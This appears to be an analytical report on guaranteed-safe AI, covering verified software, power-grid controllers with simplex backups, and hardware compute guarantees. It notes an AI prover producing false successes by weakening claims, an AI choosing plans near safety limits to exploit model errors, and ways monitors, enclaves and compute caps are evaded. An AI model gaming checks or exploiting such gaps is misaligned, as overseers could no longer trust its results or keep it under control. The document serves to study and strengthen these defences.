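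An AI that writes proofs can cheat. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports on CryptoProver, a system that wrote proofs for two cryptographic libraries in real use without changing their executable code, but produced false successes along the way. A checker rejects invalid proofs, as Kleppmann says, but it can't help if the AI has weakened the claim or added a convenient assumption to the trusted base. CryptoProver's developers therefore added automatic gates that reject such changes and recheck the whole library against the human-written contracts. The gates stop only the kinds of cheating the developers thought of. Anthropic's audit of patches and DeepMind's approved specifications guard against the same problem, and any gatekeeper for a more capable AI would need similar safeguards.

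Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but isn't reassured to hear that a system has been formally verified, because people use the term to mean so many different things. The record supports that caution but gives little reason to doubt the proofs. In CompCert and the three distributed systems, the parts with proofs held up, and the problems were in adjacent parts without them. This helps defenders if the unverified remainder is small and they know where it is. Attackers will concentrate on that remainder, which is why ARIA wants to extend proofs down through the compiled code to the hardware.

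Some software will remain unverified for a long time. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that an old language such as COBOL may lack the formal definition that a proof needs, and that people may not adopt verified code even when it exists. HACMS suggests a partial answer to the problem of old code, leaving it unchanged and putting a verified barrier around it.

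### ARIA's attack weeks

ARIA's eight-week cycles each include a week of attack. A team of builders typically has two to four people and may spend up to £200,000 on computing. Each team therefore uses between a third and two-thirds of a person-year of labour per cycle, compared with 20 or more person-years for seL4. If teams can produce useful verified components with those resources, they will have answered the old objection that verification costs too much.

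The attackers will have watched the builders at work, so a component can't survive merely because its design is secret. The attackers must document what they tried and supply a working copy of any successful attack. A team that started on ARIA's first date, 1 September 2026, would face its first attack in mid-October and could fit in eight cycles by the end of November 2027.

A successful attack would be more informative than a failed one, because the builders could trace it to a gap in the specification, a wrong assumption about the machine or a piece of unverified code. If most successful attacks exploited gaps in the specification, that would support Lim and colleagues. Attacks that exploited wrong assumptions about the machine would suggest spending more on work like Leip's.

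A week without a break would be weaker evidence. Suppose a component has a 50% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and attackers have a 30% chance of finding that flaw each week if it exists. After one week without a break, the chance that the flaw exists falls only from 50% to 41%. After six such weeks, the time the HACMS attackers had, it would be about 10%. ARIA's teams choose a new target after every cycle, so any one component won't necessarily be tested for several weeks. But attackers with good AI models may get through more in a week than the HACMS team did in six.

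ARIA's test would also be more informative if its attackers tried to break unverified software. HACMS had that comparison because its attackers had examined the vehicles before the engineers rebuilt them. If ARIA's attackers broke an unverified firewall within a week and then failed to break a verified one in the same time, that failure would be much stronger evidence for verification than it would be alone.

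## Power grids: how a guarantee about a physical system is built and how it fails

Engineers who verify software can start from the code and the processor's published rules, but a power grid has no equivalent. Its behaviour depends on physics, on the settings owners chose for thousands of machines, and on how much electricity people are using, so modelling it requires measurements as well as equations. Dalrymple and Ammann both named the grid as a promising domain for guarantees. Official investigators have also published detailed accounts of how existing grid safeguards failed.

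### An AI controller with a backup

The heated tank, with a baseline controller on standby behind the AI, uses a version of the simplex architecture. In the standard version, engineers prove in advance that the baseline controller keeps the system safe. A decision module switches to the baseline controller if a command from the advanced controller, which may be a neural network, could make the system unsafe.

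The baseline controller can't rescue the system from every state, just as brakes can't save a fast car that is a metre from a wall. A state is recoverable if the baseline controller could take over there and keep the system safe from then on. Under the switching rule in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022), the decision module must hand control to the baseline controller if the next command could make the system unsafe during the coming control period, or leave it in an unrecoverable state at the end. A system that starts in a recoverable state then stays safe, because each period ends in a state from which the baseline controller can still take over.

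A grid has infinitely many states, so nobody can list the recoverable ones. Engineers instead look for a barrier function *h*, which assigns a number to every state *x*. Two inequalities do most of the work:

- *h*(*x*) < 0 for every unsafe state *x*
- ∇*h*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *u*) + σ(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0 when the baseline controller chooses the input *u*

Here *f* is the model of how the state changes, so the first term of the second inequality is the rate at which *h* changes over time. The function σ increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. The closer *h* gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it can't go from positive to negative. Every state with a positive *h* is therefore recoverable, and engineers can show this without calculating any path through the states.

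Suppose the voltage *v* at a point on a network, measured as a fraction of its normal value, must not exceed 1.05. The baseline controller pulls it back towards 1 at a rate of 1 − *v* per second. Take *h* = 1.05 − *v*, which is negative exactly when the voltage is too high. Then *h* changes at a rate of *v* − 1, which equals 0.05 − *h*. With σ(*h*) = *h*, the left side of the second inequality is always 0.05, so the certificate is valid. If other equipment pushes the voltage up at a rate *d*, the left side becomes 0.05 − *d*, and the certificate is valid only if *d* never exceeds 0.05. An engineer has to study the network to find how large *d* can get.

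The decision module of Damare and colleagues predicts *h* one control period ahead, subtracts the largest possible prediction error, and takes control from the AI if the result is zero or less. If the AI's next command would raise the voltage by 0.02, and the prediction could be wrong by up to 0.005, the AI keeps control only while the voltage is below 1.025. A second check confirms that the state will stay within the range for which the error limit is valid. The rule for giving control back to the AI is a heuristic. Giving it back too early may cause repeated switching, but the rule for taking control away still prevents harm.

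Damare and colleagues tested the design on simulated microgrids, which are small networks that can run with or without the main grid. Each had up to three energy sources of its own. A neural network controlled the voltage at a solar installation, with a conventional controller as the baseline. The voltage stayed safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network, which is good evidence that an operator can use an AI without trusting it. But the model behind the certificate didn't represent customers' demand explicitly. The researchers imitated changes in demand by adjusting the controllers' power targets.

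*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof about the baseline controller with checks while the system runs. Ammann recommends this version, which lets engineers use baseline controllers that work well but are hard to verify. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

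The simplex architecture protects against a bad controller much better than against a bad model of the system. In Damare and colleagues' design, the decision module uses the model *f* to predict what the AI's command will do, and the proof about the baseline controller uses the same *f*. If *f* is wrong, the decision module and the baseline controller can fail together.

### A worked example with frequency

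European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second, and large generators spin in step with it. If a power station fails, the remaining generators make up the shortfall for a moment by giving up some of the energy of their spinning parts. They slow down, and the frequency falls. Engineers describe the stored energy by the inertia *H*, which is the number of seconds for which it could supply the system's full power. Just after a loss, the frequency falls at a rate of

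*f*₀ · Δ*P* / (2*H*)

hertz per second, where *f*₀ is the normal frequency and Δ*P* is the share of supply lost.

Suppose an AI decides every half-hour which power stations will run, and a gatekeeper must check that the grid would survive the sudden failure of any one of them. The specification allows the frequency to drop by at most 0.8 Hz, to 49.2 Hz. The model assumes that no station supplies more than 5% of the total power and that reserves restore the balance after 1.5 seconds. Nobody knows the grid's inertia exactly, so the model allows any value from 3 to 6 seconds.

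The worst case is an inertia of 3 seconds. The frequency then falls at 50 × 0.05 / 6, or about 0.417 Hz a second, and has dropped by 0.625 Hz when the reserves restore the balance, so the plan passes. The calculation is cautious in one respect, since it counts no reserve power until all of it has arrived, whereas real reserves build up gradually.

It also shows which states are recoverable. A failure can lower the frequency by 0.625 Hz, so the frequency must be at least 49.825 Hz beforehand to stay above 49.2 Hz. If it drifts below 49.825 Hz in normal operation, the decision module should take control from the AI and let the baseline controller raise the frequency again.

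The proof remains valid if one of its assumptions is false, but the grid may not stay within the limit:

| Situation | Supply lost | Inertia | Rate of fall | Drop after 1.5 s | Within 0.8 Hz? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case in the model | 5% | 3 s | 0.417 Hz/s | 0.625 Hz | Yes |
| Less inertia than the model allows | 5% | 1.5 s | 0.833 Hz/s | 1.25 Hz | No |
| Two stations fail together | 10% | 3 s | 0.833 Hz/s | 1.25 Hz | No |

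Reserves can also deliver less than promised. If they deliver only 83% of the promised power, 0.85% of supply is still missing after 1.5 seconds. In this simple model, the frequency keeps falling at 0.07 Hz per second and passes the limit about 2.5 seconds later.

A capable AI could make small modelling errors more dangerous. Inertia comes mainly from large spinning power stations, which may not be the cheapest to run. Suppose the gatekeeper estimates each plan's inertia separately and accepts any plan with at least 2.34 seconds, because the frequency drop is then at most 0.8 Hz. An AI that minimises cost will tend to choose plans close to that limit. If it picks one with an estimated 2.4 seconds and the estimate is 5% too high, the drop is 0.82 Hz and the guarantee fails. The same error would be harmless in a plan with 6 seconds. An AI trying to cause a blackout could pick the same risky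 plans and justify them by their low cost.

### Great Britain, August 2019

Britain's grid operator, ESO, relied on a similar calculation, though not on a formal proof. It estimated the inertia, identified the largest loss it had to cover, and arranged enough reserves to keep the frequency within limits. According to its own *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), ESO was prepared that afternoon for a loss of 1,000 megawatts (MW).

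At 16:52 lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protective equipment cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, and about 150 MW of small local generators disconnected, as the operator expected. Almost at once, the Hornsea offshore wind farm cut its output by 737 MW and a 244 MW steam turbine shut down at the Little Barford gas-fired power station, bringing the total loss to 1,131 MW.

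Some small generators had protective settings that disconnected them if the frequency changed faster than 0.125 Hz a second. The frequency falls at a rate of 50 Hz times the lost power, divided by twice the grid's stored energy, which was about 210,000 megawatt-seconds. That gives 0.119 Hz a second for the 1,000 MW loss planned for, but 0.135 Hz a second for the actual loss of 1,131 MW. Any loss above 1,050 MW would exceed the 0.125 Hz limit, and about 350 MW more generation disconnected when the actual loss did.

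The reserves stopped the frequency's fall at 49.1 Hz, and it began to recover. About a minute after the lightning, another 210 MW of generation failed at Little Barford, and the operator had already used all its reserves. When the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, automatic relays cut off about 1.15 million customers to save the rest of the grid. Everyone had power again within 45 minutes.

The operator concluded that it had applied the security standard correctly. In its simulations, a loss of 1,000 MW left the frequency above the 49.5 Hz limit. The frequency had also stayed above that limit on 1 July, when a cable from Belgium failed while carrying 1,000 MW. But the stored energy was slightly lower that day, and the same formula gives an initial fall of 0.124 Hz a second, just below the setting that would have disconnected more generators.

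Ofgem, the energy regulator, agreed in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) that the standard didn't require the operator to cover both large failures at once. But it identified a different fault, on a double power line near Saltend in Yorkshire, that would have cut off power stations supplying 969 MW. Small generators would have disconnected too, bringing the total loss to at least 1,600 MW. The operator didn't believe the standard required it to count those small generators, and counted them only when the risk was high or it made economic sense. So a fault of a kind the operator had to plan for could have caused a similar outage.

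Ofgem also found weaknesses in the numbers behind the calculation. The operator had used only eight events from 2016–17, when the grid had more inertia, to estimate how much inertia customers' equipment contributed. The fastest reserves delivered 17% less than they should have, although Ofgem thought full delivery would not have prevented the cuts. Small generators lost between 1,300 and 1,500 MW in all, possibly more than the large stations lost, and local network companies weren't monitoring the small generators' output in real time.

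Hornsea's trouble came from its turbine control software. The wind farm had shown the same instability ten minutes before the lightning strike, and its owner had planned to install an update four days later. The grid operator had relied heavily on the owner's statement that the wind farm met the technical rules, but the operator's assumption that Hornsea would keep running through a brief fault was false. Dickson had raised this kind of problem by asking how anyone would know that the machine in use is the one in the proof.

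The relays, the last line of defence, disconnected 892 MW of demand, but net demand on the national grid fell by only about 350 MW. Ofgem inferred that about 550 MW of local generation was also lost. Some of the companies the operator was paying to supply reserves lost their connections too.

A formal model could have helped with part of this. Its builders would have had to state whether small generators counted, and a checker could then have found the Saltend problem. The model could have revealed the fault at Hornsea only if it had included the turbines' control software in enough detail, but the operator had a limited understanding of that system.

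### Iberia, April 2025

The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 exposed a different weakness. A grid can have enough generation and still have dangerously high voltage in one region. Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid and depends on the balance between total supply and demand, but voltage varies from place to place. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work.

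The trade publication Digital Substation gives the sequence of events. That morning, the grid operators' calculations had shown that the system could survive the loss of any single component. The first generators disconnected at 12:32. In the province of Badajoz, more than 700 MW of solar power disconnected in a single event because the voltage was too high, and nearly 1,000 MW more followed across five provinces in the next two seconds. Once the voltage on the 400-kilovolt network rose above 435 kilovolts, each disconnection helped cause others. Links to Morocco and France failed, and by 12:33:29 the blackout was complete.

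ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member panel to investigate the blackout. In its final report, summarised by ENTSO-E (2026), the panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and rapid cuts in generators' output. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel called the failure to control high voltage a "key" factor. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, rising voltage and cascading disconnections of generators had never before been part of a blackout in the continental European grid.

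The model in the worked example doesn't include voltage, so it gives no warning of such an event. It would show the first disconnections only as lost supply. The assumption that stations fail one at a time would also be wrong, because high voltage can disconnect many generators at once. In Britain, too, one lightning strike set off several failures that the operator's standard treated as separate.

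The usual emergency response also fails to address high voltage. Automatic relays disconnect customers when the frequency is low. In Iberia, they acted too late to stop the cascade, and they were poorly suited to its cause because disconnecting customers lightens the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

### Adding voltage to the proof

*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) uses models that include voltage as well as frequency. It places a filter between an existing controller and the generators. The filter is designed to satisfy a set of barrier inequalities while changing each command as little as possible. Before the system runs, a separate program calculates a region that contains every path the grid could take under a stated range of disturbances. If the region contains no unsafe state, the grid is safe for the period covered.

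The certificates cover two standard test grids. On a grid with four generators, voltages stayed within 5% of normal for 1.5 seconds while demand rose by 2%. On a grid with ten generators, the frequency stayed within 0.5 Hz of normal for 2.5 seconds during a similar rise in demand. Both certificates allow for a forecast error of about 1%. The second certificate took about eight minutes to compute.

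These are mild events compared with those in Britain or Spain. When Albustami and colleagues simulated a generator failure on the smaller grid, the filter reduced the drop in frequency but didn't keep it within limits. On the larger grid, demand rises of 15 and 20% pushed voltages out of bounds even with the filter, though at 20% it prevented a collapse that occurred without it. The researchers also began work on a grid with 140 connection points, but the software couldn't build the necessary equations in a practical time.

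They had first tried to cover a much broader range of disturbances, limited only by how abruptly demand could change. That range included demand rising to thousands of times its normal level, which would have made any certificate useless, so they restricted it to small deviations from a forecast. Hatfield-Dodds had this difficulty in mind when doubting that a sound model could be tight enough to be useful. The narrower model is tight enough, but it is sound only when the forecast is nearly right, and the forecast won't be nearly right when a large generator fails without warning.

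The filter's guarantee also holds only if the generators' controls can influence voltage and frequency throughout a region of states. Albustami and colleagues tested this condition at 30 random points but did not prove it for the whole region. Their theory does not cover equipment that reaches its physical limits, which is common in an emergency.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) handles much larger systems by assuming that the dynamics are monotone, meaning that raising any variable or input now never lowers any variable at the next step. Suppose two variables each lie between 0 and 1, and the only danger is that a variable gets too high. If a simulation shows that starting with both at 1 leads to a safe state, then every other starting point in that square also leads to a safe state and doesn't need its own simulation.

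They trained neural networks to act as barrier functions and checked the inequalities at a small number of such corner points. The largest example, with 13,659 variables arranged like a standard test version of the European grid, took about 13 minutes and 13,666 simulator runs. Sampling the whole space densely would have required at least 2¹³⁶⁵⁹ samples.

However, each point in this model has only a phase angle, which describes the timing of its alternating current relative to the others. The model has no voltages, so like the frequency model it would miss the cause of the Iberian blackout. It also gives the controller a separate input at every point, but Albustami and colleagues note that points without a generator have no local means of controlling voltage. A voltage limit also doesn't directly fit the condition that only higher values are dangerous, because a voltage can be too low as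 well as too high. Alavi and colleagues point out that adding variables can turn other systems into monotone ones, but researchers would still need a sound model of the grid's voltages to start from.

Other researchers verify neural networks that plan how much power each generator produces. Operators make these plans by solving a problem called optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest combination of generator outputs within the grid's limits. A neural network can learn to do this, but some of its plans may break a limit. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) calculated the worst violation over all permitted inputs, which can be larger than any in the test data, and found that it could be substantial. In 24 of 35 evaluations, the worst overload was on a line next to the slack bus, where a generator makes up any mismatch left by the plan.

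*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) goes further by including the worst case in the training, so the network learns to reduce it. If the resulting bound is within the grid's limits, every plan the network produces is safe in the model. Otherwise, the operator at least knows how bad a violation could be. Exact calculations of the worst case generally work only for moderately sized neural networks and linear constraints, so larger problems require looser bounds. These guarantees apply only to a grid running steadily, so they don't cover the seconds after a fault.

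The certificates for the largest systems leave out voltage, and the models that include it cover only small grids and mild disturbances. ARIA's programme page gives no results from a grid controller that would fill these gaps.

### Whether a monitor repairs the guarantee

In the worked example, a monitor and a backup can provide a second guarantee that needs weaker assumptions. This counts against Hatfield-Dodds's view that nobody who really believed they had a guarantee would need a monitor.

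Suppose the inertia is actually 1.5 seconds. After a 5% loss, the monitor measures a fall of 0.833 Hz a second, twice the maximum the model allows. At that rate, the frequency would reach its limit in 0.96 seconds, but the reserves need 1.5 seconds. If the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to confirm the reading, and the relays take another 0.2 seconds to disconnect 5% of demand, the frequency drops by only 0.33 Hz. An engineer could prove in advance that this backup works for a 5% loss whenever the inertia is at least 0.625 seconds, a much weaker assumption than the original 3 seconds.

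The backup's guarantee is also weaker. The first proof showed that a power station could fail without anyone losing power, while the second shows only that cutting off some customers will keep the frequency within its limit. Britain's relays similarly disconnected about 4% of national demand in 2019, which prevented a much larger blackout. They responded to low frequency whatever had caused it, so they didn't depend on an accurate estimate of inertia or a correct list of which generators might fail.

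Monitoring therefore protects against some model errors, but only if the monitor detects the error early enough for the backup to act. The backup must also work under the conditions that made the first model fail. In Iberia, a monitor that measured only frequency would have missed the rise in voltage until generators began to disconnect, and disconnecting customers wouldn't have dealt with the cause. A voltage monitor would help with that failure, but engineers would also need a backup that could lower the voltage quickly enough.

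Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that formal models at least make those assumptions explicit. The British outage supports this. Whether small generators counted towards the loss depended on how the operator interpreted its standard, and a written model would have let other people challenge that interpretation before the outage. But people can't challenge an assumption that nobody thought to write down, such as the assumption that generators will stay connected as long as the frequency is safe.

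Ammann also suggests approving an AI controller only for a limited time, and shutting it down or switching to a safe mode if it fails its next verification. A grid operator could check each half-hour's plan against a fresh estimate of inertia instead of relying on one wide range all year. That would catch gradual changes, such as solar panels replacing spinning generators. Half-hourly checks would have been much too slow for the Iberian blackout, where the whole cascade took less than 90 seconds.

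## Hardware: proofs about chips and limits on computing

People design chips to follow written rules, so engineers can prove much more about a chip than about a power grid. Every general-purpose AI also has to run on chips, so a guarantee about the hardware might limit what the AI can do even if nobody can prove anything about how it reasons.

### What engineers prove about chips

Designers describe a circuit in a hardware language, much as programmers write code. According to *Scalable Formal Verification in High-Level Hardware Languages* (Dobis, Schuiki and colleagues, 2024), design software can turn this description into a physical layout for manufacture, a software model for testing, or a logical formula for proving that the circuit meets a specification.

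Arithmetic units suit proofs well because mathematics defines the correct answer. In 1994 customers learned that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong, and Intel set aside $475 million to replace the chips. A divider for 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, which would take about 10²² years to test at a billion a second. In 2023 engineers reported proving such a divider correct in seven and a half hours of computing by splitting the problem into smaller parts.

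A processor core's specification is its instruction set, which defines what each instruction must do to the chip's registers and memory. A modern core works on several instructions at once, so engineers try to prove that the result is the same as if it had run them one at a time. Often they can prove this only for short sequences of instructions.

Engineers also verify cache protocols. Each core keeps its own copies of data, and the protocol must ensure that no core changes a piece of data while another is still using an old copy. In a simple protocol, a core's copy is invalid, shared or modified, so four cores have 81 possible combinations. A computer can check these one by one, but 64 cores have about 3 × 10³⁰, which is too many to check. Engineers can instead prove, for any number of cores, that every permitted step preserves the rule that if one core may write to a piece of data, no other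 core holds a valid copy of it.

Nobody has found such a convenient rule for a whole chip, so engineers still check whole chips mostly by simulation, running the design on huge numbers of random and hand-picked programs before manufacturing it. Adding firmware, the low-level software built into a device, makes proofs harder still. Jayasena and Mishra (2023) explain in *HIVE* that the number of combined hardware and firmware states can explode. Experts can write simplified models of the hardware by hand, but this is slow, and a mistake can lead to an incorrect proof.

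In 2026 AI provers began to connect these layers. Alcides Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists several announcements from that autumn. The start-up Harmonic is using its AI prover, Aristotle, on hardware and software. SF-Tensor is formalising PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's chips, so that people can prove programs for those chips correct. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs about open-source libraries already extended down to a formal model of a RISC-V processor. Fonseca points out that earlier projects usually verified a small core of the software or a simplified model of it.

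Much of this work assumes the hardware follows the processor's rules and proves that software behaves correctly under them. It doesn't show that a manufactured chip obeys them, and memory chips vulnerable to Row Hammer violate those rules.

### A guarantee processor beside the AI chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put a small trusted processor beside each AI chip to check what the chip is doing. Dalrymple came up with the concept, and ARIA commissioned a three-part report on it. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing the AI chip and this "guarantee processor" inside one secure enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could then sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train" without revealing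 the model or the exact figure.

The device could also enforce a rule by refusing to run a computation that breaks it. If it only certifies compliance, its owner can break the rule and stop supplying certificates, and other parties then have to decide how to respond.

The guarantee processor has to monitor all the relevant activity, apply the rule correctly and accept new rules only from the agreed parties. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical part of the report, suggests that the processor could recompute a random sample of the AI chip's work to detect false records. An update to the rules might need signatures from, say, four out of five governments. The processor can be small and its design public, so it is the part best suited to formal verification.

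Other parties also need to know that a certificate came from a genuine device running the approved software, which remote attestation is meant to show. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that a processor signs a report on its own state with a secret key, and that the signature can be traced back to the manufacturer. This evidence is only as reliable as the secure hardware, the manufacturer's signing system and the list of approved software, which must be kept up to date.

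The enclosure protects the key and the connections between the chips. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show inspectors that someone opened it. To enforce a rule against an owner who no longer cares about being caught, the enclosure must disable the AI chip before the owner can bypass the guarantee processor. Both kinds must release as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Repairs are also a problem, because technicians may have to open the enclosure. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare chips so that technicians rarely have to do this.

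### Counting operations

Advocates often propose a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A large training run uses thousands of chips, so no chip can enforce the cap from its own count. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each guarantee processor keeps a log with a count for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. It attaches the log to everything it sends, and the receiver copies any count that is higher than the one in its own log.

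Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If they passed along only a running total, A would receive 3,000, add its own 2,000 again and report 5,000. With a separate entry for each chip, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

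The log counts all the work that could have affected a result, whether or not it did, so it is close to a sound overapproximation. Petrie and Aarne note that it may miss work that never leads to a message. If a thousand chips attempt a problem and only the successful one sends its answer, the log leaves out the work of the other 999.

A developer could also stop just below the cap, save the model and load it into a supposedly new run as ordinary data. The design would therefore either require an auditor to vouch for large inputs or delay them. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷, and the delays alone would add up to more than two years.

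A cap on computing can be proved to hold because checking it only requires counting. But the count doesn't measure a general AI model's goals or how people will use it. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for software vulnerabilities, where the device can't detect whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

### Agreements between rivals

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that proofs can help people who distrust each other reach agreements, and uses a compute limit as an example. Two governments might promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If they rely on ordinary tests and audits, each has to show the other a lot about its models, and may give away military or commercial secrets. With checkable guarantees, each could run its own proof checker on the counting software and then accept signed certificates from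 the other's data centres. Cryptographers can also build zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

This would improve on current practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that regulation in the European Union, the United States and Britain has relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to check them.

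Better verification doesn't by itself make governments want an agreement. Petrie and colleagues' simple model suggests that an agreement could last if cheating gave no more than a 75% chance of winning the race and the parties thought uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. Dalrymple, a co-author, now puts that risk below 10% and has given up on worldwide coordination.

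### Whether the proof matches the machine

Dickson's question of whether the physical machine is the one described in the proof is especially serious here, because the machine's owner may be the one trying to cheat. The transistors and wires might differ from the design because of a manufacturing defect or a deliberate backdoor. Ammann suggests that flexHEGs could provide the cryptographic authentication, but a valid signature shows only that the signer had the key. If someone copies the key into another machine, that machine's certificates look equally genuine.

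So the answer to Dickson depends mostly on the factory and the enclosure. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that inspectors from rival blocs watch production, assign finished devices to buyers at random, and test about one device in a thousand. Laboratories would take detailed images of some of the tested devices and compare them with the approved design.

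If *n* devices are faulty and inspectors sample a fraction *p* of all devices, the chance that they pick at least one faulty device is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If inspectors sample one device in a thousand, the chance of finding at least one faulty device is 63% when there are 1,000 of them, but only about 10% when there are 100 and 0.1% when there is one. Sampling is therefore more useful against someone who needs thousands of altered chips for a secret training run than against a thief who needs one to extract a model. These figures assume that inspectors recognise any faulty device they sample. If only imaging would reveal the fault, and laboratories can afford to image only a tenth of the sample, the chance of finding any of 1,000 faulty devices falls to about 10%.

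Rival blocs could also each supply their own guarantee processor for every device, which would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor then wouldn't be enough to compromise the device. But the component that compares the outputs would need an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They concede that physical defences are "much less amenable to formal verification" than the processor's logic, and think the enclosure may need a completely new design, developed jointly by experts from both sides.

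The mathematics helps with part of Dickson's problem, because a government doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the counting software or its proof. But the government still has to trust a physical process that gives statistical evidence, much as inspectors of nuclear sites do.

### Attacks on commercial enclaves

Commercial processors already offer a weaker form of this protection. Intel and AMD server chips include secure enclaves, which are meant to protect customers' data and programs even from the server's operator. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that defeats these enclaves. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with physical access to a server can extract secret keys, including ones that can be used to undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which is supposed to confirm that workloads are protected. The attacker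 could then run AI workloads without that protection.

In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, as it did after two earlier attacks. That may be reasonable for a cloud customer whose main worry is remote hackers. It doesn't work for a compute agreement, because the party under suspicion owns the building and has years of access to the machines.

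The designers of flexHEGs had expected this weakness. Six months earlier, Petrie and Aarne wrote that existing enclaves probably weren't secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. They also thought governments could probably defeat the best enclosures then available, though nobody knew the cost per device. They argue that security only has to be good enough to make cheating not worthwhile, and they propose adding random inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers.

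Ansari likewise recommends tamper-evident hardware, by analogy with nuclear inspections, instead of hardware that nobody can break. Suppose an owner secretly alters 10,000 chips out of 100,000 and inspectors examine 50 at random. If every alteration leaves a visible mark, the inspectors have about a 0.5% chance of finding none. If they recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, that chance rises to about 8%.

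Inspectors could also avoid relying on each chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between an entire cluster and the outside world. Rivals would then have far fewer points to watch and wouldn't need a processor they both trust. They would still have to make sure the cluster had no other connection.

### Chips already sold and a falling threshold

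A perfect flexHEG in every new chip wouldn't control the chips that people already own. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Aarne and Petrie suggest taking a census of existing chips, then recalling some to fit them with guarantee processors. The alternative is to wait for the old chips to become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEGs would replace the others in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer begins serious work. They wanted the technology ready by 2027. In April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip compute metering as a research problem without working prototypes. *Toward a Global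 Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which also describes flexHEGs as conceptual, recommends simpler measures in parallel. One is offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new signed licence.

Hidden clusters matter more if the cap is low. Recent proposals would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach three of these limits, assuming each chip is equivalent to an Nvidia H100 and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

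| Hidden chips | Power | What an observer might see | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A large cooling plant, visible by satellite | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |

Satellites can find most clusters of 10,000 chips if nobody tries to hide them, but smaller clusters are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined owner might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

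Better training methods weaken a fixed limit on computing because they reduce the amount needed for any given ability. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ operations today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. After a little over six years it takes only 10²⁴, which 1,000 hidden chips could perform in a month. A cap of 10²⁷ operations would no longer prevent anyone from building the dangerous model. Lowering the cap to match would extend it to many more computers, including small clusters that inspectors can't find.

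Aarne and Petrie reply that the same advances help developers with more computing power, who will stay ahead and can use their better models to build defences. They think governing the most capable models of the day is enough, even as older abilities become cheap. This is plausible if defences spread faster than the dangerous abilities. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a model that can help design one is still dangerous when someone else has a better model.

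### A test that rivals could believe

A convincing test of flexHEGs would use a working cluster of current AI chips, with guarantee processors and enclosures that two rival governments had inspected. The cluster would train a large model for several weeks with normal repairs, since data centres won't keep using enclosures that cause constant false alarms. Each government's attackers would then control the building for several months, with full design documents, chip-imaging equipment and a large budget. They would succeed if they obtained a valid certificate for a training run that broke the cap without the inspectors noticing.

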